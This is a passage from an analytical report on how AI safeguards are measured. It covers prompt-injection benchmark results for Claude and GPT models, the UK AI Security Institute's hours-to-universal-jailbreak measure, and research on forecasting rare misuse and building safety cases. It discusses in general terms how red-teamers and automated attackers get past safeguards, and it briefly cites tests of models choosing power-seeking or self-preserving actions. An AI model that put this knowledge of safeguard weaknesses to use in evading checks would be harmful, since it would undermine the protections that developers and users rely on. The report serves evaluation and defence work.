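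Both limits also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic called the evaluation "adaptive", but it did not report that anyone revised the attacks to get past the updated safeguards. For the September version, which has 110 scenarios, Anthropic stopped calling the test adaptive and explained that testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. The zero is therefore best read as a result against known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed how quickly such results can stop holding. The zero is still good evidence that the update stopped attacks that had been working.

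The July card again reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, this time for Opus 5 in "auto mode". This mode uses probes to inspect the material an agent reads for injected instructions, and a classifier to block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks had succeeded in 11 scenarios. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article from the technology site The Decoder, went further than the evidence. Anthropic claimed only that no attack in the test had succeeded.

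### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

The most widely quoted result in the July card compares Claude with other companies' models on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan developed it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The attacks come from public competitions. The July version covered 28 scenarios and used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The probability that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. On a single attempt, it was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol.

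Anthropic's July card uses phrases such as "we selected" and "we evaluated", which suggest that Anthropic ran the test. Its September card attributes the choice of attacks and the testing to Gray Swan. Gray Swan is a separate company, but it also works for Anthropic, and Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own model performed best.

The test conditions probably didn't favour Claude, because Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the other models ran through their public services, which may have included some. The competitions can also bias the results, because participants tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of those models, and Anthropic warned that this made its figures unsuitable for direct comparison.

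OpenAI's later results support the main finding. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27.0% for Sol on a larger version of the benchmark, worse than the figure Anthropic had given. The table shows the probability of success within 15 attempts in the three cards that used the benchmark.

| Model | Anthropic, July (1,130 attacks) | Anthropic, September (1,804 attacks) | OpenAI, September (1,810 attacks) |
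|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 8.5% |

The claim that Sol was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5 is much less certain than the claim that it was more vulnerable. An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios equals about half of one scenario breaking, so one weak scenario could account for the whole figure. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled, although a change in the safeguards may explain part of the increase. Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better than Astra, but OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, and the two sets of attacks differed slightly.

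"Within 15 attempts" also means something different here than in the Shade tests. The benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, so the figure describes an attacker who tries 15 attacks written by other people and doesn't adapt after each failure.

Schneier (2026), a security researcher, quoted the comparison in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

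### OpenAI's own tests

When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, it reported only how well they resisted known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Sol a perfect score of 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, and 0.910 against stronger attacks through search and function-calling. It does not show how either score would change with repeated attempts. A reader who saw only the perfect score would not have known that outside attacks would succeed 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

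On 3 August, OpenAI added better tests that used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which users try to override a model's higher-priority instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, the hidden kind that Anthropic tests, so this is the figure to compare with Anthropic's.

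In September, OpenAI reported that the share of indirect attacks its models resisted had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means that the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts fell only by a factor of about three, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Counting success over 15 attempts rather than one probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's internal rates would imply a fall from about 44% to 3% within 15 attempts, which is still far larger than the fall on Gray Swan's benchmark.

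A likely reason is that OpenAI also used an automated red-teaming agent of this kind to train Astra, so Astra may have learned to resist mainly that attacker. OpenAI published both results, and the external one is the better guide to how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

### A stronger attacker and a different fallback

The September card shows how much Anthropic's coding results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking.

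| Coding test of Opus 5 | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| July, earlier attacker | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| September, earlier attacker | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

The first two rows use the same attacker, and the increase between them comes from an older model answering some of the requests. In September, Anthropic first ran these tests with its classifiers for cyber and biological misuse turned on. When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the coding tests, that model was Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack and gave 57% of the valid answers in the second row.

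With the earlier attacker, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. A classifier had diverted 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. With the stronger attacker, the overall success rate was 56.87%, but again no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier was meant to prevent misuse by users, but by diverting requests to Opus 4.8 it made those users more vulnerable to attacks by outsiders. These results may overstate Fable 5.1's own resistance, however, because the classifier had already diverted the most suspicious requests.

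The fallback does not explain all of the 90.93%, because Anthropic says some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Sonnet 5, which did not fall back to another model in the earlier coding test, had a rate of 19.47% against the stronger attacker.

In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described Opus 5 as "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). This overstated even the results available then. Opus 5 was the best Claude model on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates in coding and, without safeguards, in the browser. The July card made the narrower, more accurate claim that Opus 5 was the most robust "Opus-class" model.

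Gray Swan also found that it had mislabelled some earlier runs of the Claude 5 models as "without thinking" when they had allowed thinking. In the computer-use test without probes, the rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September, after Gray Swan had corrected the setting. Customers who had turned thinking off to save time or money would have relied on the July figure, which didn't apply to them.

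### How permissive is the test attacker?

Anthropic describes its Shade tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks, and it gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. If this is right, quoting 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary user would seriously understate the safety of Opus 5.

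This argument is strongest for a private system with good monitoring. It is weaker for a coding product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own copy, where the victim won't see the failures. They also may not need many attempts at any one victim because, as Anthropic points out, one malicious instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

The coding attacker was also more limited than the description suggests. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it had information about the scenarios but no training against Opus 5. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the July card came out.

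The test can therefore overstate what a typical attacker will achieve while understating what the best one could. The jump from 0.56% to 90.93% is strong evidence that it understates the best attacker, even though part of the jump comes from the fallback. Anthropic was right to publish the higher figure and to make the stronger attacker its main coding test. It had made a similar change in February, when it replaced a computer-use attacker that no longer got past Opus 4.5 when the model used extended thinking. Against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, the old attacker had a 7.14% success rate within 200 attempts, and the new one had 85.7%.

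### Inferences for deployers and release decisions

A company that wants to use one of these models should start with the result for its own type of task and settings, because a low attack success rate in coding may not carry over to an agent that operates a graphical interface. In Gray Swan's September benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The company should also check whether its product runs the safeguards used in the test and which model answers when a classifier intervenes.

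The probes are probably worth having, since they reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. These results don't give the probability of a breach, which also depends on how often the agent encounters malicious content and what it can do. Anthropic warns that the risk is greatest when an agent can both read private data and take actions. Attacks still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios with the probes on, so it would be unwise to give a coding agent access to valuable secrets on the assumption that it will ignore every malicious instruction.

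No prompt-injection section in these cards gives an attack success rate that would block a release. OpenAI's three areas of severe risk do not include prompt injection as such. Anthropic released Fable 5 after finding that the underlying model did worse than Opus 4.8 in the browser with the safeguards then in use, and said it was planning to deploy updated safeguards. If Anthropic had required a new model to be at least as robust as the one it replaces, with the safeguards customers will have, it would have had to deploy the updated safeguards before the release.

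A fixed limit on attack success would require larger tests. To show with 95% confidence that attacks succeed within ten attempts in fewer than 0.5% of browser scenarios, Anthropic would need about 600 scenarios without a successful attack, and it had 129. It would also have to consider false alarms. In February, an update to its browser safeguards raised the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 from one to three out of 389, but cut false alarms in live use by a factor of 15. Anthropic adopted the update, probably rightly, but a rule based only on attack success rates would have rejected it.

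## The UK AI Security Institute's measure of hours to a universal jailbreak

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks work, but not how hard it is to find one that works. The UK's AI Security Institute measures that difficulty by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

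### What the institute measured

The institute's testers pose as attackers. A universal jailbreak counts only if it makes the model comply at a high rate with requests that the developer has trained it to refuse. In this comparison, all the requests concerned biological misuse. The jailbreak for the first system, Model A, succeeded 98% of the time, and the one for Model B succeeded 89%.

The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense because serious misuse usually takes many requests. OpenAI says in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would have to put in rapidly increasing effort and would get worse results.

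Against Model A, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known technique. Model B required a new and more complex attack, which the AI Security Institute expects would take a novice far longer to develop. The institute still broke Model B, as it has every other system whose safeguards it has tested. It says these jailbreaks reliably extract information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

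### What hours add to a success rate

The two jailbreaks had similar success rates, so a table of ASRs would make Models A and B look about equally weak. But Model B took many more hours to break the first time.

This difference matters less to an attacker who uses the jailbreak repeatedly. If finding it takes H minutes and each use takes u minutes, then the average effort for n answers is:

Effort per answer = H/n + u

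Suppose each use of the jailbreak takes one minute. A single answer then takes 421 minutes of effort with Model B and 11 with Model A, a 38-fold difference. Over 420 answers, the average is two minutes per answer with Model B and just over one with Model A.

If someone publishes a jailbreak technique, H falls to almost zero for everyone else. This had already happened with Model A, so the 40-fold figure partly compares applying an old attack with inventing a new one. Model B's seven hours could drop to minutes if its jailbreak leaked, and stay there until the developer fixed the problem. A developer that relies on jailbreaks taking a long time to find also needs to detect and fix leaked ones quickly.

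The institute argues that breakable safeguards are still useful because they give governments and companies time to prepare. Any given AI capability gets cheaper to build each year, so eventually some system will offer it without good safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay that point, creating an "adaptation buffer". A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break offers little protection against a well-funded group, but it may stop many people who lack the skill.

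### Differences between domains, developers and types of access

Davies (2025) gave three more comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. All three also appear in the Trends Report.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |
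| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The gap between types of request within a single model is almost as large as the gap between Models A and B. Davies thinks this explains why a new model often looks robust in its system card, yet people quickly post examples of it producing toxic text. The card and the posts can both be accurate because they concern different requests. The institute found that coverage can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

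The 20-minute figure for open-weight models probably understates their disadvantage. Anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't patch copies people already have, so an attacker never has to repeat the work.

### Investment and general capability

More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack in a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. The institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference between Models A and B. Davies says that people once expected smarter models to become hard to jailbreak simply because they would understand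 what an attacker was doing.

A low R² does not show what accounts for the other 90% of the variation. The comparison within one model is better evidence that targeted work matters, since the model's capability is the same whether the request is about pathogens or something else. Davies attributes the 30-fold difference in that comparison to companies' dedicated investment in defending against a subset of misuse requests. The subject of the requests may also explain part of the difference. The institute notes that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

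More recent results from OpenAI also suggest that training for robustness has a large effect. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8%. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of the next generation, resisted 73.8%, although OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable, resisted 97.3%. Capability may therefore help once developers have trained a model for robustness, but it did little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

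### Results from 2026

The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report. Its list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, included no second edition as of 26 October 2026, so there is no newer official version of the comparison between Models A and B. The newer figures come from OpenAI's system cards and concern cyber misuse.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and there is no equivalent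 figure for the ones customers got.

The institute and OpenAI went through several rounds of attacks and repairs on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. By the time of release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

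The GPT-5.5 figure of six hours is for requests about cyberattacks, while the Model B figure of seven hours is for requests about biology, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped. Cyber is probably harder to defend because so many legitimate users need similar help. In 2025, the institute needed only 10 minutes for requests outside biology on one model. If those requests were at all comparable to the cyber ones, six hours would be a large improvement.

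### Weaknesses of the measure

Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says the institute is working on better ones. The time depends partly on luck, since a tester may try the right idea first or last. If Model B's seven hours came from a single search with the same chance of success in every minute, the average time for equally skilled testers could be anywhere from about two hours to about 280, at 95% confidence. If 10 minutes is accurate for Model A, where the technique was already known, the true ratio between the two models' times could be anywhere from 11 to more than 1,600. This simplified calculation suggests that the improvement was real but that the 40-fold figure is not precise.

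Testers also improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. OpenAI says many of its outside red-teamers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. An hour of expert work in 2026 therefore probably achieves more than an hour in 2024, so the time needed to find a universal jailbreak could stay the same while safeguards get much better. The institute could separate the two effects by randomly assigning new testers of similar skill to an old system and a new one.

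The number of hours also depends on how much access the testers have. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, let it read the safety monitors' reasoning, and turned off some protections and enforcement. For GPT-5.6, testers saw the exact wording of the policies and got immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Outsiders have none of this access and risk losing their accounts, so they would probably need longer than the institute did. Readers can't tell how much longer outsiders would need if a system card gives only the institute's hours.

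Automated attacks may make human hours a less relevant measure. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that would take a person a week requires very little labour if software can find it overnight. Its difficulty then depends on computing power and on whether the developer notices the attempts.

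Computing time is also a flawed measure. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which is about 80 years on a single chip. The best jailbreak it found initially let an attacker complete 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI had strengthened them. The institute's experts still found working jailbreaks, often within hours, so the automated search did not guarantee that the safeguards would stop skilled people with good access. For Astra, OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one portion of its search, but that figure included only computation by the model under attack. OpenAI also said that its attackers had become more efficient, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it searched less thoroughly.

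Another option is to measure the cost in money, which can combine labour and computing. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models under identical conditions. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the test's attackers did not succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had already found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 by then, so the attackers' failure does not show that the model cannot be jailbroken.

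If the testers had stopped testing Model B after five hours without finding a jailbreak, the accurate result would have been "more than five hours", not "none". Stopping after the first success also loses information, because the second jailbreak might take another seven hours or another ten minutes. Repeated rounds of testing, such as those on GPT-5.6, could provide this information if OpenAI published the time for each round. Rising times would be evidence that OpenAI's repairs fix more than the particular jailbreaks reported.

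Even a perfect count of the hours to a universal jailbreak would not measure danger. The institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Two public readings

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, took the optimistic reading. It said that "huge strides are being made" and described the longer time to jailbreak as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". It also said that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but it left out that the figure concerned only biological misuse and that the shorter time came from a public technique. The phrase "model generations" also suggests a general trend, although the institute had compared two systems. Computer Weekly exaggerated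 this further by writing "multiple model generations".

A 40-fold increase also sounds more reassuring than the measured times, because Model B still took about one working day of expert effort to jailbreak. A company that advertised its model as "40 times harder to jailbreak" would be overclaiming unless it also stated the domain, the testers, the older model and the hours.

The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result under the heading "A universal jailbreak bypassed every safeguard" and wrote that it took "just six hours" to develop. This is accurate for the version the institute attacked. But most people who want to misuse a model aren't expert red-teamers with inside information about its safeguards, so a developer that called its safeguards useless on this evidence would be under-claiming.

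The statement that every system was broken was true both when breaking one took 10 minutes and when it took seven hours, so it can't show whether safeguards are improving. A release threshold that required no universal jailbreak would have blocked every system the institute tested. A minimum number of hours is a more workable threshold, provided that the developer fixes the domain, the testers' skill and their access in advance, and repeats the test after changing the safeguards. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 met most of the requirements for an accurate public claim, since OpenAI gave the hours, the domain and the success rate, and admitted that the institute had been unable to verify the final version.

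## Two research methods for estimating harm at deployment scale

Attack success rates and hours to a jailbreak measure what happened during a test. A release decision also depends on what happens after release, when a model may answer millions of requests and meet an unknown number of attackers. Two papers from 2025 try to estimate this. One forecasts rare failures across far more requests than a developer can test. The other uses the effort needed to evade safeguards to estimate expected harm per year, which a developer can compare with a fixed limit.

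### The elicitation probability

Developers often test a request by sampling one answer and recording whether it is harmful. This loses information because a model's answers vary, and a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each request's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to that exact request shows the unwanted behaviour.

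Much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. As users send more requests, the highest probability among them is likely to rise. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that this rise follows a fairly regular pattern, so a small sample of requests can help predict the highest probability in a much larger one.

Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The first step converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

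ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm falls roughly along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, about one should belong to the top 1/n, so setting S equal to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst request:

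ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. The same calculation is easier if p is written as 10^(−x), because every tenfold increase in the number of requests then multiplies x by a constant factor less than one.

### From 4,000 requests to 4 million

In an invented example, a developer tests 4,000 requests. The fitted line puts the top 1 in 400 at an elicitation probability of 10^(−5) and the top 1 in 4,000 at 10^(−4). The exponent x has fallen from 5 to 4, so the factor is 0.8.

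| Number of requests | x | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 40,000 | 3.2 | 0.06% |
| 400,000 | 2.56 | 0.28% |
| 4 million | 2.05 | 0.90% |

The worst of 4 million requests would produce a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. But someone who found that request and sent it 300 times would have about a 93% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

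The developer may care more about the total number of failures. If the same line described all requests, not only the riskiest, the average elicitation probability would be about 2 in 10 million. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 4,000 requests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Over 4 million uses, the model would fail 0.86 times on average, with about a 58% chance of at least one failure. Multiplying 0.86 by the average harm per failure would give the expected harm, although Jones and colleagues don't estimate harm.

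The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the 0.001% figure were wrong by a factor of two, the forecast for 4 million requests would be 0.3% or 1.9% instead of 0.9%.

Measuring such low probabilities by sampling also requires many answers. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand answers to a single request. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes only a single pass through the model. This calculation does not count answers that give the same information in other words.

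### Forecast errors

In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more.

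Larger samples improved the forecasts. When the team used 900 requests to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. A developer that relies on an underestimate will overstate its model's safety in public claims.

The errors were much smaller in a more realistic experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error for the worst request was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But that experiment covered at most 10,000 requests per substance, and the failures were common enough to measure with a few hundred answers each.

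None of these tests reached the scale of a real deployment. The largest extrapolations covered roughly three orders of magnitude, such as from 4,000 requests to 4 million, while popular models answer billions. Jones and colleagues think the same line would extend that far, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. Given the errors they measured, a developer would need a wide safety margin. If a forecast of 0.02 failures were too low by a factor of 50, the expected number would be one.

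### Ordinary users and attackers

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. For ordinary traffic, a developer can approximate this by sampling past conversations or running a small beta test. Jones and colleagues also tested a case without attackers. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a business gives a model to set it up as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Then they forecast whether any of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, or 0.19 on questions where no prompt in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. Multiple-choice answers may not predict how a model acts, but the method suits this kind of failure, in which many customers each do something slightly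 different and none of them is trying to cause harm.

Real attackers adapt by dropping requests that fail and building on ones that nearly work, so their thousandth request isn't a random draw from the same pool as their first. The attackers in the misuse experiments didn't adapt, and Nasr and colleagues showed that results from such attackers can be badly misleading.

A published jailbreak is even further outside what the forecast covers. If 1,000 of the 4 million requests in the invented example copied a jailbreak that worked half the time, the model would give about 500 harmful answers instead of the forecast 0.86. The forecast would still be correct for the traffic the developer had sampled.

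### Measuring the effort to evade safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example uses a hypothetical developer, and its claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less expected harm per year than some limit T. Three of the six researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

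The developer first narrows the threat to one route to large-scale harm and one kind of attacker. Here, the attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. Experts then write a set of requests that such an attacker would need to make.

Next, a red team tries to get answers to as many of the requests as possible, in any order, while the developer records the time. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The testers earn money for success and own no shares in the company, so they have no reason to hold back. They also get at least the resources and information that a novice would have.

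Banning the testers' accounts would slow the test down, so the developer tells the testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The resulting curve shows how much time an attacker must spend on evasion to get a given number of requests answered. It includes the time needed to keep using the model, which the institute's measure of hours to a first universal jailbreak does not.

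### The uplift model

The developer then estimates the annual risk in three situations: without the assistant, with an unguarded version, and with the guarded version. The formula is the same each time:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

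Only p(t) differs between the three situations. Experts estimate it for attackers without the assistant, and tests of dangerous capabilities help them estimate it for the unguarded version. The red team's curve supplies the rest:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as with the unguarded assistant, but later. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some attackers give up before then.

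In another invented example, there are 100 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. For every month of useful work with the assistant, an attacker spends two more months evading its safeguards. An attacker with three months therefore achieves what an unguarded assistant would allow in one month, and an attacker with 12 months achieves what it would allow in four.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts per year | Success without the assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
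|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 0.73 expected successes per year, or $730 million of expected damage. Safeguards reduce this to 0.05, or $50 million. If the limit is $100 million, the developer can release the assistant only with safeguards.

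The safeguards have removed the assistant's benefit for 90 of the 100 attackers, so all of the remaining uplift comes from the ten who persist for a year. The release decision therefore depends on ten people the red team never studied. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| Ten times as many attempts | $500 million |
| 20 attackers persist for a year and 50 stop after a month | $100 million |
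| Evasion takes half as long (success rises to 0.3% in 3 months and 2.4% in 12) | $200 million |
| Year-long attackers succeed 1.4% of the time without the assistant | $10 million |
| No safeguards | $730 million |

The harm estimate is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, and red teaming can't measure either. Experts could easily be wrong about each by a factor of ten. The estimate also depends heavily on how often attempts succeed without the assistant, because uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without it, and both rates are small and poorly known. A better red-team exercise would reduce the uncertainty about evasion time but not about these other quantities.

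The formula needs a correction for cases where evasion takes so long that attackers are less likely to succeed with the guarded assistant than with no assistant. The formula then gives a negative uplift, which would be accurate only if attackers kept spending time on an assistant that didn't help them. A developer should assume that they would give up on it and count the uplift as zero.

### Hours, patches and continued monitoring

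The UK institute's experts needed six or seven hours to find some universal jailbreaks. In the uplift model, that delay is a weak barrier if the jailbreak keeps working. Seven hours would add only about 4% to a month-long attempt of 160 working hours, so the risk would be close to that of the assistant without safeguards. If the developer patched the jailbreak every day and each replacement took another seven hours, attackers would spend most of each working day looking for new ones. The speed of repair therefore matters more in this calculation than the first seven hours. The safeguards Clymer and colleagues describe include updates every 24 hours.

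Clymer and colleagues use testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers, so that errors tend to overstate the risk. But the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. Doubling each of four inputs (the number of attempts, the share of attackers who persist, their added chance of success and the damage) makes the estimate 16 times as high. They warn that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

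After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and the developer reruns the risk model with the new results. If the forecast risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the annualised risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the AI's answers to cause harm.

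In the invented example, one month at the unguarded level and 11 at the guarded level would give about $107 million for the year, slightly above the limit. The true figure would probably be lower, for the same reason that the simulated risk rose slowly. But the simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, and publicity could well attract more. A month at the unguarded level would also be far too long for a cyberattack that takes a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

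### Unknown attackers and correlated failures

Better estimates of the number of attackers would help the second method most. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to assess how much AI increased the attackers' speed, scale and depth. Cases like these show that real attackers exist, but a company can count only the attackers it notices.

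Another method is to collect guesses systematically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. For these models, human experts and AI models simulating experts estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. The estimates come with ranges, which a release committee needs to judge whether harm estimated at $50 million could be $500 million. Agreement among the experts would not prove them right, however, because large-scale attacks using AI are too rare to check most of their estimates against.

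Both papers also assume some events are independent when they probably aren't. Every customer uses the same model, so one flaw can make thousands of requests fail together, and one jailbreak can help every attacker. This dependence doesn't change the expected harm if the average probabilities are right. For example, an expected 0.05 successes could mean a 5% chance of one success or a 0.5% chance of ten at once. The expected damage is the same, but a government would probably worry more about the second case. A limit on expected harm doesn't distinguish between them, so a developer could add a limit on the probability of a very large loss.

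Correlation also makes the test itself less informative, as in Anthropic's browser tests. The sample could miss a whole cluster of related failures, which would then have no effect on the fitted line.

Attackers can also change models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI sets out its methods and a minimal standard for safeguards, warns that they may look for a model that helps them more readily. In the uplift model, if a rival's assistant gives the same help, good safeguards prevent less harm and a release adds less harm. The estimates therefore depend on whether "no assistant" means a world without this product or a world without any comparable product. A developer that doesn't specify which could get a reassuring number just by comparing its product with those of careless competitors.

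### Anthropic's verbal ratings

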